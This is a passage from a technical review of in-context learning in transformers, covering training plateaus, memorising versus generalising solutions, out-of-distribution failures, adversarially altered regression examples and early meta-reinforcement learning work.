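The simulated losses matched the predicted plateaus well. On each plateau after the first, the layer learns in context by approximately performing principal component regression, which fits coefficients along the directions of greatest variance and ignores the rest. Later directions take longer to learn because the time needed, starting from small initial weights, grows with the inverse square of the direction's variance. The direction with variance 0.1 takes about 16 times as long as the one with variance 0.4.

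The difference between the two versions comes from the value weights. In the merged version, one value weight multiplies a whole matrix, so every entry of the matrix gets a strong signal once that weight has grown. In the separate version, each head has to grow its own value, key and query weights from near zero to learn a single direction. Heads with several key-query pairs fall in between, since the pairs share a value weight. With eight input directions, training had eight plateaus with one pair per head, four clear plateaus with two pairs, and two plateaus with four pairs.

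The staircase is probably the better model of real transformers, because they keep keys and queries separate. Zhang and colleagues saw the same contrast when they put the softmax back. But larger starting weights shortened the plateaus, and with the largest ones the loss fell smoothly from the beginning. The optimizer also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that all heads learn at the same time under an idealised form of Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of its updates across directions.

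The merged and separate versions reach the same solution. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) also reports that the two end with similar weights when training data are plentiful, though separate matrices did better on new tasks when data were scarce.

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, removed the saddle point by merging the key and query matrices and fixing the value matrix, so that the prediction no longer contains a product of trainable weights. This makes the loss bowl-shaped, and the equations of training have an exact solution, even for a finite set of training prompts. Each component of the weights approaches its final value exponentially, at a rate set by the loss's curvature in that direction. The training loss starts falling immediately even though all weights start at exactly zero, where both of Zhang and colleagues' models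 would stay forever.

So a single layer can learn to do regression in context smoothly. The suddenness comes from multiplying trainable weights that start out small. What the layer learns, however, depends on the data. With only 10 training prompts, Bai and Huang's model memorised them just as smoothly and got worse on new ones.

### How softmax heads divide the work

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, proved a similar result for one layer of softmax attention. Each sequence contains several regression problems, each with its own part of the input and its own output. Their simulation used three problems, three heads, 30 input numbers and 100 examples.

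Training has three phases. During the warm-up phase, the loss falls slowly while each head begins to specialize in one problem. This specialization starts from small differences in the initial weights. If a head's output weight for a problem is slightly larger than the other heads', its attention weights for that problem grow faster, which then makes the output weight grow faster too. In the emergence phase, each head quickly becomes specialized in a single problem, the heads stop interfering with one another, and the loss drops. In the convergence phase, the weights approach their limits.

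The initial weights determine which head solves which problem, well before this specialization has much effect on the loss. Specialization eventually makes the error smaller than that of the best possible single head by a factor equal to the number of heads.

However, the proof assumes a special starting point, in which each head's key and query weights are equal and all the weights already line up with the directions that separate the problems. The theorem doesn't cover a fully random start, where the network would also have to find those directions.

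### Stages in deeper networks

Theory of this kind doesn't extend to ordinary transformers, so researchers have to measure their stages instead. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), first released as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues did this without deciding beforehand which abilities to look for. They tracked the local learning coefficient, which is lower when there are more ways to change the weights slightly without affecting the loss. They marked a stage boundary wherever the coefficient briefly levelled off, then checked what had changed in the network.

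During the first 1,000 training steps, the predictions of a regression transformer with about 50,000 weights shrank towards zero, which is the best answer for a model that ignores the examples in its context. It learned to use the examples between steps 1,000 and 40,000. Later, up to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical sequences but became worse on unusually large inputs.

A small language model with two attention layers developed in a similar order. By step 900 it could predict the next token from the current one alone, and by step 6,500 it had learned common short phrases. During this second stage, the heads that would later form an induction circuit began to write to and read from the same part of the residual stream, although neither the outputs nor the attention patterns yet showed a measurable sign of the circuit. The heads that attend to the previous token then strengthened,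 followed by the induction heads, and in-context learning improved between steps 8,500 and 17,000.

These are case studies of two small models. Training with other seeds produced similar stages, but Hoogland and colleagues don't claim that the stages are universal. They also haven't shown that changes in the learning coefficient cause the changes in behaviour.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, offer an explanation for why models first learn to predict without context. In a one-layer transformer with small starting weights, the gradient on the key and query weights is close to zero at first, while the embedding and output weights can grow immediately. The model therefore learns how common each token is and reaches another saddle point before the key and query weights begin to grow. Experiments on ordinary text showed the same order.

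### Does each stage lower the loss?

Training may be able to assemble an optimizer piece by piece, because even a single layer that implements one gradient step is useful. One step removes about half the loss on von Oswald and colleagues' tasks, and networks with more layers get closer to zero. Akyürek and colleagues also found that trained networks most resemble gradient descent, ridge regression or exact least squares depending on their depth. If every additional step helps, there should be a path of decreasing loss from a crude optimizer to a good one.

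But these comparisons are between separately trained networks, so they show that a deeper network has more to gain, not that a single network acquires its steps in order. The best evidence from within a single run is the staircase in the loss, where the layer does useful regression on every plateau after the first. Even there, each drop adds another direction of the input, so the network gets a broader version of the same one-step method. The two-step looped network is a closer case, because it resembled plain gradient descent early in training and GD++ later. The early stages in Hoogland and colleagues' models also lower the loss, but a model that always predicts zero is not doing an early form of regression.

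The main evidence on the other side comes from copying. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reduces a two-layer circuit to two numbers, one for how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token and one for how strongly the second layer attends to matches. The loss is flat where both numbers are near zero and drops steeply once both are around 1. Language models show a similarly abrupt change. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measured how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models of many sizes, the difference was below 0.15 before a narrow window early in training and about 0.4 after it. It stayed small in one-layer models because they have no second layer to use what the first one copies.

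Yet copying does form, for two plausible reasons. In text, information about the previous token is useful by itself because it helps to predict common phrases. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that previous-token heads may already contribute to this before the induction circuit exists. In regression on random numbers, copying isn't useful by itself, so the explanation has to be that a loss surface that looks flat is rarely perfectly flat. If the starting weights contain a little copying and a little use of copies, strengthening both together lowers the loss slightly, and gradient descent can follow that slope.

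The plateau gets much longer as the number of parts increases. If the output in the earlier example were a × b × c, with all three starting at 0.01, the plateau would last about 200 steps instead of about ten. These numbers don't carry over to real networks, most of which train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales small gradients. Zucchet and colleagues found that plateaus became much longer without Adam. Still, a mechanism made of many parts that are useless separately would probably take far longer to appear than any mechanism in these experiments.

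Another objection is that the architecture leaves little for training to learn. The merged single layer already multiplies examples by targets and compares them with the query, so training only has to set the learning rate. When von Oswald and colleagues trained on a fixed set of tasks, a few thousand tasks were enough for the layer to match gradient descent almost perfectly, which they attribute to a strong bias in the layer itself. For softmax attention, *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) attributes in-context learning to the architecture and the data distribution together.

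This objection is strong for the single layer, because learning gradient descent there is little evidence of whether training can build an optimizer from general-purpose parts. It is weaker for the two-layer network, where training had to develop two different operations, copying and taking a gradient step, and combine them. But this mechanism has only two parts, and it formed only when the first layer had a softmax, which makes copying easy.

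## When does training favour a general learner over memorised tasks?

Training favours a general learner when the data contain too many distinct tasks for the model to memorise easily, though some models lose the general method if training continues. Most of the regression experiments so far drew a new function for every sequence, so memorising functions would not have helped. When tasks repeat, a model can also do well by memorising them.

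### Two solutions to the same training data

Suppose the training data contain only M regression tasks, with coefficients w⁽¹⁾ to w⁽ᴹ⁾, and every target includes random noise with variance σ². The best predictor for these data is a memorising solution. It stores all M lists of coefficients and averages them, giving more weight to the ones that fit the examples in the prompt:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

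The weights pᵢ add up to 1. Each is the probability that task i produced the examples, if all tasks were equally likely beforehand.

If the coefficients can instead be any numbers, drawn from a standard normal distribution, the best predictor is ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here the rows of X are the example inputs and y lists their targets. This is the generalising solution, and it stores no tasks.

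As an example, take a single coefficient, a noise variance of 0.25, and two training tasks with coefficients 1 and 3:

| Examples in the prompt | Memorising solution | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| One from the training task 3: (1, 3) | 3.00 | 2.40 |
| One from a new task, 2.5: (1, 2.5) | 2.96 | 2.00 |
| Ten copies of (1, 2.5) | 3.00 | 2.44 |

The memorising solution needs only one example to identify a task from training. On a new task, it puts more weight on a wrong answer as examples are added, while ridge regression approaches the right one.

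### A switch at thousands of tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) varied the number of training tasks and checked which formula a transformer's predictions matched. The main model had eight layers and received up to 16 examples, each with an input of eight numbers. It was trained on 128 million sequences regardless of the number of tasks.

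With up to about 64 tasks, the model matched the memorising solution and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it gradually moved towards ridge regression. To find a sharper boundary, the researchers trained on more sequences from the same tasks. This extra training moved the model away from ridge regression when there were 2¹⁴ tasks (16,384), but closer to it when there were 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, even though the memorising solution has the lowest possible training loss.

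Raventós and colleagues call the result non-Bayesian because the memorising solution is the correct Bayesian prediction when the prior includes only the training tasks. Above the threshold, the transformer did worse than this predictor on the training tasks and much better on new ones, although the training loss did not reward success on new tasks. Whether the result counts as non-Bayesian depends on the choice of prior, since ridge regression is also Bayesian if the coefficients are normally distributed.

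The researchers tested whether the transformer was still memorising, but too imprecisely to tell thousands of tasks apart. They replaced each stored task with a small cloud of similar tasks and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred version.

The threshold also grew slowly with input size, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for inputs of 8 numbers to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32. A memorising solution would need exponentially more tasks to cover the larger spaces equally well.

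### Why linear attention switches much earlier

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* that, for a single linear attention layer, the transition falls where the number of tasks k equals the number of input dimensions d.

When contexts are very long and noise-free, the layer's one preconditioned gradient step multiplies the task's coefficients by a fixed matrix. To do well in training, this matrix only has to leave the training tasks' coefficients unchanged. With eight dimensions and four tasks, the training data determine what the matrix does in four directions. A slight penalty on large weights sets it to zero in the other four, so on average the layer misses half of a new task. With eight tasks or more, the training data cover every direction. For k training tasks in d dimensions, the gap between the error on new tasks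 and on training tasks is therefore 1 − k/d up to k = d, and zero beyond it.

For inputs of eight numbers, this theory gives a threshold of 8 tasks, while Raventós and colleagues found one above 16,000. The two thresholds measure different things, so they don't conflict. A single linear layer can't compute the exponentials in the memorising formula, so "memorising" in this theory means ignoring directions that the training tasks don't use. Lu and colleagues also assume that the layer trains on a fixed set of sequences, whereas Raventós and colleagues generated new sequences throughout training. Finally, Lu and colleagues define the threshold as the point where the error gap closes, while Raventós and colleagues define it as the point where further training starts to favour ridge regression.

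They also trained a small softmax transformer, and its error gap came close to zero with fewer tasks than dimensions. They suggest that the stronger architecture may need fewer tasks, but a small gap only means that the model does about equally well on old and new tasks, which would also be true of a model that always answers zero.

The two studies do agree that the threshold grows roughly in proportion to the dimension. For nonlinear targets, the relevant dimension depends on the architecture. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares a layer that receives fixed nonlinear features of the input with one that receives the input itself. In the first case, the number of tasks matters relative to the number of features, which can be much larger than the number of inputs. Given enough training data, the layer with fixed features can also fit a small pool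 of training tasks more closely.

### Weighing fit against complexity

These thresholds say when a model changes its solution, but not why it would ever choose the one with the higher training loss. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the choice as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They treat a transformer's prediction as a weighted average of the memorising and generalising solutions, and calculate the weights from

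log(P_mem / P_gen) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising solution's loss is on the training data. The two K terms measure complexity, which the researchers estimate as the compressed file size of the code and stored data that each solution needs. They fit the constants α, β and γ to the transformers' predictions.

Early in training the first term is small, so the simpler, generalising solution dominates. As the number of training steps N grows, the memorising solution's better fit counts for more and can eventually outweigh its complexity. Adding tasks delays this because the memorising solution must store a longer list and the two solutions make more similar predictions. If the complexity term is 10, γΔL is 0.01 and the exponent on N is ½, the two solutions have equal weight after a million steps. If more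 tasks double the complexity term and halve ΔL, they reach equal weight only after 16 million steps.

With constants fitted to only some of the training conditions, the formula also predicted the transformers' behaviour in the others. In regression, it explained 97% of the variation in their predictions on average, and it did about as well on a classification task and on estimating the mix of balls in an urn.

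On this account, training on more tasks may only delay memorisation, however many are added. Wurgaft and colleagues found that their urn models drifted slowly towards memorising even with many tasks, and they dispute Raventós and colleagues' claim that extra training then moves models away from it. Raventós and colleagues had trained small models for up to 2 million steps without seeing a reversal above the threshold. But under the formula, memorisation can take extremely long, or never happen, when the two solutions make nearly the same predictions, so no finite run can settle the dispute.

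Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that file size is only a rough measure of how hard a solution is for a transformer to implement. The formula also assumes that both solutions exist and describes the balance between them, but not which circuits implement them or how those circuits form.

### Two circuits and two thresholds

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, by Gibson, Cui and Reddy, identifies such circuits in two-layer transformers trained on sequences from K different Markov chains, each with ten states. In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. A model can generalise by counting what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. It can also memorise, by identifying which of the K chains produced the sequence and looking up that chain's probabilities in its weights. Both methods have cruder versions that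 use only how often each state occurs.

The generalising models used an induction head, while the memorising models used a circuit the researchers call a task recognition head. Its first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, and its second attention layer averages these codes into a task vector. The last feed-forward network combines this vector with the current state to make the prediction. When the researchers replaced one chain's task vector with another's, the model predicted according to the second chain, which is strong evidence that the vector identifies the task.

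They found two thresholds:

| Number of chains | First full solution | After long training |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorising | Memorising |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Generalising | Memorising |
| Above about 7,000 | Generalising | Generalising |

The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gets most of the further training signal, so a small lead can decide the outcome. Slowing the learning of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorising by giving the model the identity of each chain raised it tenfold.

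The upper threshold is extrapolated from how quickly the time before memorising grows as K approaches 7,000. A second estimate, from the share of chains that models had memorised, is about 5,000. The threshold seems to depend on how many chains the network can store and retrieve. In a simplified version of the circuit, removing one hidden layer from the last feed-forward network lowered the corresponding threshold by a factor of ten.

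The task recognition head can also generalise without an induction head. With enough chains and a large enough task vector, the simplified circuit learned to read the transition probabilities from the vector. So a task vector in a language model doesn't show that the model is only recognising a task from its training.

### General learners that fade

Between the two thresholds, the model learns the general method first and later switches to memorising. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in regression transformers. With an intermediate number of tasks, the models first behave like ridge regression and then specialise in their training tasks. The paper also explains this by a changing trade-off between loss and complexity, but it measures the complexity of the trained network, using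 the local learning coefficient. Raventós and colleagues had already seen small models move away from ridge regression during training. This happened later when there were more tasks, and four times as many tasks roughly doubled the time it took.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar sequence for documents generated from a set of topics. It calculates that the specialised solution's excess loss is about half the number of parameters in the data-generating process divided by the number of training tokens. For example, if there are 100,000 parameters (1,000 topics over a vocabulary of 100 words), reducing the excess to 0.01 takes about 5 million tokens. Until there are enough tokens to learn the topics, a method that relies on the context can do better.

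In all these cases memorising eventually gives a lower training loss, so it isn't surprising that training favours it. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that in-context learning faded even where it was enough to solve the training task. Their transformers saw eight labelled images of handwritten characters, then had to label a ninth. Three of the eight always came from the same class as the ninth, so the model could copy their label. But each class kept the same label throughout training, so the model could store the labels in its weights instead.

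The researchers gave a model familiar images with new labels to see which method it used. Its accuracy on this test rose early in training and then fell back, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same setup had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. A penalty on large weights prevented the decline for as long as the researchers trained. The penalty helped when applied to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder but not when applied only to attention, which suggests that it works by limiting how much the model memorises labels.

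Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined the internals of a smaller version with two attention layers and found that the model's final method is a hybrid. The model has memorised which label belongs to the query image but can only output that label if it appears in the context. The second layer does almost the same job before and after the switch to this method, attending to a label and copying it to the output, but the first layer changes. At first it attaches each label to the image just before it, as in-context learning requires. Later, each label attends to itself, and the model matches it with the query using stored knowledge.

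This shared layer helps explain why in-context learning appears even though it doesn't last. When the researchers trained a model on data that only in-context learning could solve, it stopped improving for a long time. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a fully trained model that had ended up using the hybrid method. Because that layer had earlier taken part in in-context learning, they repeated the test with second layers from models trained only on data that required the hybrid method. Only layers from the middle of training helped. In-context learning therefore seems to depend partly on the development of the method that later replaces it.

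The researchers also prevented the fading by changing the data. When the context contained the exact query image instead of another drawing of the same character, in-context learning lasted, presumably because matching became easier. Even with the original kind of data, fading does not always happen. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) reports synthetic runs in which in-context learning was still present after millions of steps, even though the model could have solved the task from its weights. The paper suggests that the outcome depends on how hard each method is to learn.

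### Data, model size and the path of training

The data have the largest effect in these experiments, and variety matters more than quantity. Below Raventós and colleagues' threshold, more sequences from the same tasks made the model worse on new tasks. In Singh and colleagues' 2023 experiments, in-context learning faded more slowly with more character classes but faster with more images per class. It appeared and faded later when some classes were moderately more common than others, but never appeared when the mix was very uneven. Variety can also speed up learning, according to *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), because a model that has learned what the tasks share learns their differences faster.

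Model size has no such consistent effect. Larger models often memorise more because they have more room to store tasks. Raventós and colleagues' four-layer model switched to ridge regression between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, about an eighth as many as their main model needed. Making it wider or deeper raised the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues also found more memorising in models with wider feed-forward layers. In Singh and colleagues' image task, however, models with longer token vectors kept in-context learning for longer, and depth made no consistent difference. They suggest that in-context learning and memorisation compete for space in the residual stream, so extra space lets them coexist.

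The path of training matters most near a threshold. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models on 94 Markov chains, varying only the random seed. Some formed an induction head early, while others still had none after 50,000 steps. Order also matters in the image task. After the hybrid method had fully formed, in-context learning did not appear, even when the researchers switched to data that normally produce it.

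Developers can't tell from the training loss which solution a model has reached, since the loss kept falling while in-context learning disappeared. They have to test the model on tasks that are missing from the training data. Nobody knows how to divide a large body of text into separate tasks and count them, which makes this testing difficult for language models and means the thresholds from these experiments don't carry over directly. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the many rare words in ordinary text may delay the disappearance of in-context learning, which could be why nobody had yet reported it in large language models.

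## How far does the learned regression algorithm work outside its training data?

The learned algorithm works only to a limited extent outside its training data, and how it fails depends on the network. A single linear attention layer fails on the same problems as gradient descent with a fixed step size, which supports the claim that it performs gradient descent. Standard transformers also fail on problems that gradient descent or least squares would solve easily, so they have learned a less general method.

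### Larger inputs

Each gradient step multiplies the error by 1 − η × curvature, and the curvature grows with the square of the inputs. Suppose the context holds two pairs from y = 2x, the step size η is 0.2 and the coefficient W starts at 0:

| Inputs | Each step multiplies the error by | W after one, two and three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75 |
| 2 and 4 | −1 | 4, 0, 4 |
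| 3 and 6 | −3.5 | 9, −22.5, 87.75 |

Doubling the inputs in the first row changes the error's sign but not its size, and tripling them makes the error grow 3.5-fold. Least squares would give 2 in every row. The transformer can't use a smaller step for larger inputs, as a programmer would, because its step size is part of its frozen weights.

Von Oswald and colleagues tested their trained linear layer on inputs from wider ranges than those used in training. Its loss rose steeply, following the same curve as the loss of gradient descent with a step size tuned to the original range. They also tested the layer, which had been trained only on uniform inputs, on normal, exponential and Laplace ones, and it still matched gradient descent.

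The five-layer network matched GD++ less closely far from the training range. The remaining agreement there is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers clipped every token value to between −10 and 10 after each step in both the transformer and GD++, which forced both losses to level off. They did this to keep the deeper networks stable.

### Larger coefficients

Larger coefficients should not increase the relative error, because gradient descent that starts from zero makes predictions proportional to the targets. If the pairs come from y = 20x instead of y = 2x, with inputs 1 and 2, the estimated coefficient goes to 10, 15 and 17.5 instead of 1, 1.5 and 1.75, so the error is the same share of the right answer. Least squares and kernel smoothing also make predictions proportional to the targets.

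Standard transformers don't, as Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, found. They trained 12-layer softmax transformers on polynomials of one variable, with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1, and widened only the range of the coefficients at test time. Dividing their errors for straight lines by the average squared target gives these shares:

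| Coefficients up to | Transformer | Kernel smoothing | Ridge regression with a polynomial kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.00005 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.00006 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.00005 |

Within its training range, the transformer is the most accurate of the three methods, but its relative error grows about a thousandfold when the coefficients double. The relative errors of the other two methods barely change. The raw errors followed much the same curve for every polynomial degree from 1 to 6.

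The normalization layer just before the output is part of the explanation, because it limits the size of the network's predictions, whatever the context contains. But when Naim and colleagues trained a network without this layer, its error at the widest range was even higher, at 0.81 of the average squared target. They also multiplied all the targets in a prompt by the same factor, and the predictions of both networks grew by clearly less than that factor. So the network isn't computing the right answer and then capping it.

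Longer training, wider training ranges and different training orders changed the size of the errors but not the overall pattern. Dividing each prompt's targets by their own scale and multiplying the prediction by that scale afterwards did not help either. This is odd, because for larger coefficients the rescaling should return the problem to the range the network was trained on.

A standard transformer may approximate a method such as gradient descent or least squares on data like its training data, but these results are hard to reconcile with it running such a method on any data it receives. Fu and colleagues' evidence for a second-order method, for example, comes from predictions on the kind of data the network had trained on.

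### Inputs with a different spread

Zhang and colleagues worked out what a single linear layer does when the inputs in the prompt vary more or less than those in training. The layer's preconditioner divides by the variance of the training inputs. If the new inputs are c times as large, their variance is c² times as large and the preconditioner no longer cancels it, so with many examples the predictions are c² times too large. Noise in the targets and unusual coefficients do not cause this kind of error, and neither does an unusual query, provided the examples themselves are typical and numerous.

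Varying the spread of the inputs during training doesn't fix the single layer. Zhang and colleagues drew each coordinate's variance from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and with long contexts the trained layer's predictions averaged only a third of the true value. The layer has to use one fixed correction for all prompts, and it learns to divide by 3, so a coordinate with variance 3 comes out right but one with variance 1 comes out at a third of its proper size. It learns this correction because prompts with large variances dominate the loss, much as large coordinates did in Zheng and colleagues' rotating sequences.

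Training on varied inputs works better for deeper networks, which can compute a correction from the prompt. A GPT-2-style transformer trained on inputs with one fixed variance handled moderate changes in variance, but failed when the variances were four or nine times larger. Training on varied inputs improved its predictions at the larger variances, though at nine times it was still less accurate than least squares. The single layer fails as expected for one step of gradient descent, but least squares is unaffected by the scale of the inputs, so it would not produce the deeper network's remaining error.

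Softmax attention may also handle unusual queries poorly. In the simplest case, tripling the query triples its scores, which changes attention weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 to 0.995, 0.002 and 0.002, so nearly all the attention goes to one example. Naim and colleagues measured this with the effective context size, which is n for equal attention to n tokens and 1 for attention to a single token. When they drew queries from a range nine times wider than in training, the effective context size fell to about 1.8 in the first layer. However, flattening the attention weights did not restore accuracy, even when they trained new networks with flattened weights, so narrow attention can't be the only cause of the errors.

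A learned optimizer can still work on data from outside its training distribution. Zhang and Cao proved this for a softmax layer that is trained once and then applied repeatedly to a classification task. The labels in this task are always +1 or −1, so their scale can't change. With enough repetitions, the layer's error is at most roughly proportional to the number of input dimensions divided by the number of examples.

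### Longer contexts

A linear layer should predict better when its prompt contains more examples than the training prompts did, but only up to a point. A layer trained on prompts with 10 examples of 10 numbers has a learning rate of about 0.48, which stays fixed however many examples it later receives. As the number of examples grows, its predictions approach 48% of the true values, and its squared error falls from 52% to 27% of the error of a model that always answers zero.

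Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this. One part of the error shrinks like 1/M, where M is the number of examples in the test prompt. Another part shrinks like 1/N², where N is the number of examples in each training prompt, and adding examples to the test prompt doesn't remove it.

This calculation assumes that the layer divides by the actual number of examples. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the factor η/N is part of the weights, so extra examples act like a larger step. If the context contained the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) four times each, each step would flip the sign of the error instead of halving it. Softmax weights avoid this problem because they always sum to one. Chen and colleagues proved that their trained softmax layer generalizes to other context lengths.

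Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on prompts of 40, 70 or 100 examples, and in each case the error spiked once the test prompt exceeded the training length. Accurate extra data should not make gradient descent or least squares worse in this way. The researchers suspect that the spike comes from the models' learned position codes, which keep their random initial values at positions that training never reaches. If they are right, the spike results from how the network encodes its input and is weak evidence about its learning algorithm.

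### Other classes of functions

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer on sequences drawn half from dense linear functions, with 20 nonzero coefficients, and half from sparse ones, with two. Given 16 examples, the model did about as well on each class as a model trained on that class alone, so it could identify the class from the context and use a suitable method. A model trained only on sparse functions did badly on dense ones, which least squares would fit exactly from 20 examples.

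They then trained a model on straight lines and cosine waves of one variable. It predicted both well, but its predictions became erratic when the examples came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, unless one of the two dominated. Given the same examples, a model trained only on lines roughly predicted the line of best fit, the same mistake least squares would make.

The erratic predictions are more revealing because gradient descent on a fixed set of features could not produce them. When gradient descent starts from zero, its predictions are linear in the targets, so its prediction for a sum of two functions is the sum of its predictions for each. If it predicted the line and the wave correctly, it would also predict their sum correctly. The model trained on both seems instead to use one of two methods, and its training never rewarded combining them.

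The model also failed on waves with extreme frequencies. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of a billion training sequences would have had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The failure on fast waves is weaker evidence of poor generalization, because no method can determine them well from a few examples.

### Contexts that mix two tasks

*When Context Sticks* tested what happens when a prompt switches between linear and quadratic functions of two inputs. It trained transformers on both kinds of function but never on a switch within one sequence. With no linear examples first, more than two quadratic examples were enough to bring the error on a quadratic query close to zero. Placing linear examples before the quadratic ones raised the error, and further quadratic examples lowered it again, by less and less each time. Switching from quadratic to linear functions had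 a similar effect.

A learner that ran least squares exactly would make much the same mistake. Least squares gives every example equal weight, so with plenty of data from both tasks it finds an average of the two solutions, weighted by the number of examples from each. After 10 linear and 10 quadratic examples, the quadratic part would be about half its correct size. Another 10 quadratic examples would raise it to two thirds, and 10 more to three quarters, so the returns would also diminish. *When Context Sticks* has no least-squares baseline, so it can't show whether the transformers recovered faster or slower than least squares would.

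The order of training affected the results in a way that least squares can't explain. Models trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest on quadratic queries, though they had partly forgotten linear functions. Models that saw both in random order throughout training recovered least. The same study cites an experiment by Coleman and colleagues in which the language model Vicuna-13B answered every question about a short story correctly when the context contained only that story, but only about 75% when it contained eight stories.

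### Altered examples

An adversary can manipulate gradient descent's prediction by changing one example. A linear layer with the factor η/N = 0.1 predicts 3 for a query of 3 after the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). Changing the last target from 4 to 49 makes the prediction 0.1 × 3 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 49) = 30. Least squares is no safer, since changing that target to just 24 makes it predict 30. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) proved in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* that an adversary can force a trained linear layer to give any output by changing only the input or only the target of one example.

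GPT-2-style transformers are also vulnerable. When the prompt contained 40 examples, changing one input was usually enough to control an eight-layer model's prediction, while attacks on the targets generally had to change several. Anwar and colleagues reasoned that similar algorithms should have similar weaknesses, so they used the attacks to compare algorithms. Attacks designed for one gradient step made the GPT-2-style models less accurate but didn't produce the intended outputs. Under attacks designed for these transformers, least squares also made very different predictions from the transformers.

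This is evidence against the models taking a single gradient step, which the layer-by-layer evidence had already made unlikely for deep networks. The mismatch with least squares is more informative, but the altered examples are far from the training data, so the models could still approximate least squares on ordinary prompts. Attacks also transferred poorly between larger transformers that differed only in their random seed, but well between smaller ones. The same training procedure may therefore produce different algorithms or different forms of one algorithm, and Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't tell which.

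*On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) reports that harmless, factually correct statements placed before a question can make a language model answer incorrectly, and that it takes more of these statements to change a deeper model's answer.

Anwar and colleagues partly defended the regression models by continuing to train them on prompts that contained altered examples, which worked about as well as including such prompts from the start. Models trained against three altered examples also resisted attacks with seven. They lost little ordinary accuracy when the attacks changed inputs and a moderate amount when the attacks changed targets. A plain gradient step cannot detect and discard an outlier, so these models must have learned to do something that it doesn't.

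## How are transformers trained to do reinforcement learning in context?

The three main ways to train a network to do reinforcement learning in context are to reward it for its performance across many related tasks, to train it to imitate other agents as they learn, and to train it to predict the best action from a record of past interactions. A network trained on reward alone is never given an example of learning, so it is the most interesting case for studying whether training can produce a learning algorithm on its own. The other two methods are easier to apply to transformers but give the model more help.

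### Reward across many tasks

Two groups published the reward-based method in November 2016, before transformers existed. They used recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) had the network play trials, each made up of several episodes of the same task. At each step the network received the new state, its last action, the reward and a flag marking the end of an episode. They kept the hidden state between episodes of a trial and reset it before the next trial, which used a new task.

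An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the weights to increase the total reward over the whole trial. This objective makes exploration worthwhile. In a maze, for example, an agent can spend the first episode searching for the target and go straight to it in the second.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) showed the effect clearly in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, using a bandit with eleven arms (actions) and five pulls. One arm pays 5 and nine pay 1. The last pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount reveals which arm pays 5. Pulling this informative arm first and then the best arm four times earns 20.55 on average, while trying the other arms in turn until the best one appears earns 11. With its weights frozen, the trained network pulled the informative arm and then went straight to the best one.

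Two standard bandit algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, didn't exploit the informative arm. UCB picks the arm with the highest average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each arm, given the rewards so far, and picks the arm with the highest draw.

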